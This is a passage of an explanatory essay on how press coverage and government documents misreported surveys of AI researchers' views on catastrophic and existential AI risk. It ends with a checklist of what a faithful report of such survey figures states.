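The general press picked up the result in April 2023, after Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) included the survey in its annual review of the field, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*. The report's chapter on public opinion lists among its highlights that 73% of NLP researchers felt AI "could soon lead to revolutionary societal change". This wording paraphrases the statement that respondents read, which did not include the word "soon" and allowed the rest of the century for such change.

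*Fortune* covered the review in Bove (2023), *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’*, and the labels again took the place of the statements.

| What respondents read, in brief | The researchers' label | What Bove wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Automation could plausibly bring changes this century on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution | "AI could soon lead to revolutionary societal change" | Almost three-quarters say AI might soon spark "revolutionary societal change" |
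| Understanding how AGI might develop, and its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | "AGI is an important concern" | About 58% called AGI an "important concern" |
| It is plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe" | 36% warn that AI decisions could lead to "nuclear-level catastrophe" |

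In the second row, the label "concern" changes the meaning of the result. A researcher who thinks AGI will be wonderful could agree that NLP researchers should study it, but would be unlikely to call it a concern. The wording in the third row presents people who ticked "weakly agree" for a statement containing the word "plausible" as issuing a warning.

Bove also referred to "researchers surveyed by Stanford", although a separate team, mostly at New York University, ran the survey and Stanford only republished it. He described NLP as the branch of computer science that develops AI, which makes 327 specialists in language sound like the whole profession. He presented the 36% who agreed with the statement as people who did not see AI's impact on society "as a positive", although 32% of the respondents who expected their own field to do more good than harm had also agreed with it.

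The Jerusalem Post took the comparison to nuclear war literally. Under the heading "How could AI lead to a nuclear catastrophe?", it noted that the survey hadn't really explained this, then discussed uses of AI in nuclear science. The survey had no reason to explain it, because the question mentioned nuclear war only to indicate the scale of the disaster. An engineered pandemic or a collapse of the food supply would also have counted if an AI system's decisions had caused it.

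The most distorted version appears in Electronic Specifier's *36% of researchers fear nuclear-level AI catastrophe*, which relies on material from Atlas VPN, a company that sold internet privacy software. The article opens by saying that more than a third of experts believe AI "will cause" such a catastrophe within the century, a much stronger claim than the one in the survey. It later misquotes the survey statement, replacing "plausible" with "possible", which weakens the claim because almost anything can be called possible.

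Michael and colleagues could have prevented some of this with less striking labels. Researchers use labels to avoid repeating thirty-odd long statements, but labels are also short enough to fit into headlines.

### "Our survey suggests not"

Coverage of the University College London (UCL) survey, by contrast, suggested that few researchers were worried about existential risk. About 3% of those who described their greatest worry named it, and Karanam, a member of the survey team, gave the boldest reading of that result. In the autumn of 2025, she asked in a headline whether AI researchers were concerned about the existential threat of AI, and answered "Our survey suggests not". She called the results "a clear corrective to the media hype" and noted that existential risk was not among the ten most common worries.

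Existential risk came sixteenth in the full table of researchers' main worries, just below inequality, which got 3.8% of replies. Each person could give only one main worry, and thousands of people had different ones, so almost every worry got a small share. Only 1.4% named the energy and resources that AI consumes, 1.2% named security and 0.9% named fraud. A small share therefore doesn't show that researchers are unconcerned about a risk such as fraud or existential risk.

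The finding supports a narrower claim that Karanam also makes, that most researchers "were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios". It fairly corrects any impression from the plane analogy that half the field is preoccupied with extinction. But the team did not ask about extinction directly, so the finding doesn't show how many researchers are concerned about it at all.

### What official documents tell governments

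Ministers and legislators rarely rely on headlines alone. The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing they have to a shared account of the science. About a hundred experts write it under Yoshua Bengio, with advice from a panel nominated by some thirty countries and several international bodies. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026.

The 2025 edition reports broad consensus that the general-purpose AI of the time lacked the abilities needed for people to lose control of it. Experts disagreed about whether people would lose control of AI in the next several years. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and some thought it had a modest chance but deserved attention because the consequences could be so severe. The 2026 edition again finds that existing systems can't pose the risk, but adds that they are improving at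 relevant skills such as working without supervision. It also notes that experts still differ widely on how likely a loss of control is.

The description separates present systems from future ones, which none of the headlines did, but it doesn't include how many experts hold each of the three positions. A minister can't tell whether most of the field or only a handful find a loss of control implausible, and the three positions may look equally common because they are listed side by side. The AI Impacts figures aren't an exact match, because they concern extinction or disempowerment over a much longer period, but they could at least have shown that the middle position, a small chance of something terrible, is common.

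British documents have come closer to judging the risk. In October 2023, shortly before the government hosted an international summit on AI safety, the Government Office for Science published a paper on the future risks of the most advanced systems. It concluded that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, but that many experts saw one as highly unlikely. This is true, but it would have been equally true to write that many experts saw at least a 10% chance of one. Mentioning only one of these groups influences how worried readers will be, even when the statement is accurate.

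A House of Lords committee reported on large language models in February 2024, a few weeks after the headlines about a 5% chance. The committee judged it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise within three years, and highly likely that they would not within ten. Unlike the other documents, its report gives a time limit, so people can check the forecast later. The committee also wanted the government to pay more attention to AI's opportunities and to nearer dangers. It had heard from experts who disagreed, but its conclusion gives its own assessment of the risk rather than describing how opinion was divided.

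The same survey answers are compatible with three different impressions. A legislator who read only the international report would think experts were divided, while one who read only the two British texts would think the danger was remote. A newspaper reader might think scientists had measured the danger at 5%.

### What a faithful report must state

An accurate account of the answers to the general question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey can be as short as this: "About 1,300 AI researchers answered. At least half of them put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity at 5% or more, and 47% put it at 10% or more. About 15% of those invited took part in the survey."

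A longer report should state:

- whom the organisers invited, what share took part, and when;
- how many people answered the particular question, and whether they were a random part of the sample;
- the wording that respondents saw, including any time limit, any assumption, and any outcomes besides extinction;
- whether the figure is a median, a mean or a share, and whether a share means "at least" or "more than" the threshold;
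- how far the answers were spread, including how many people gave zero and how many gave high numbers;
- what the same survey found when it asked a similar question in other words;
- who ran the survey and who paid for it.
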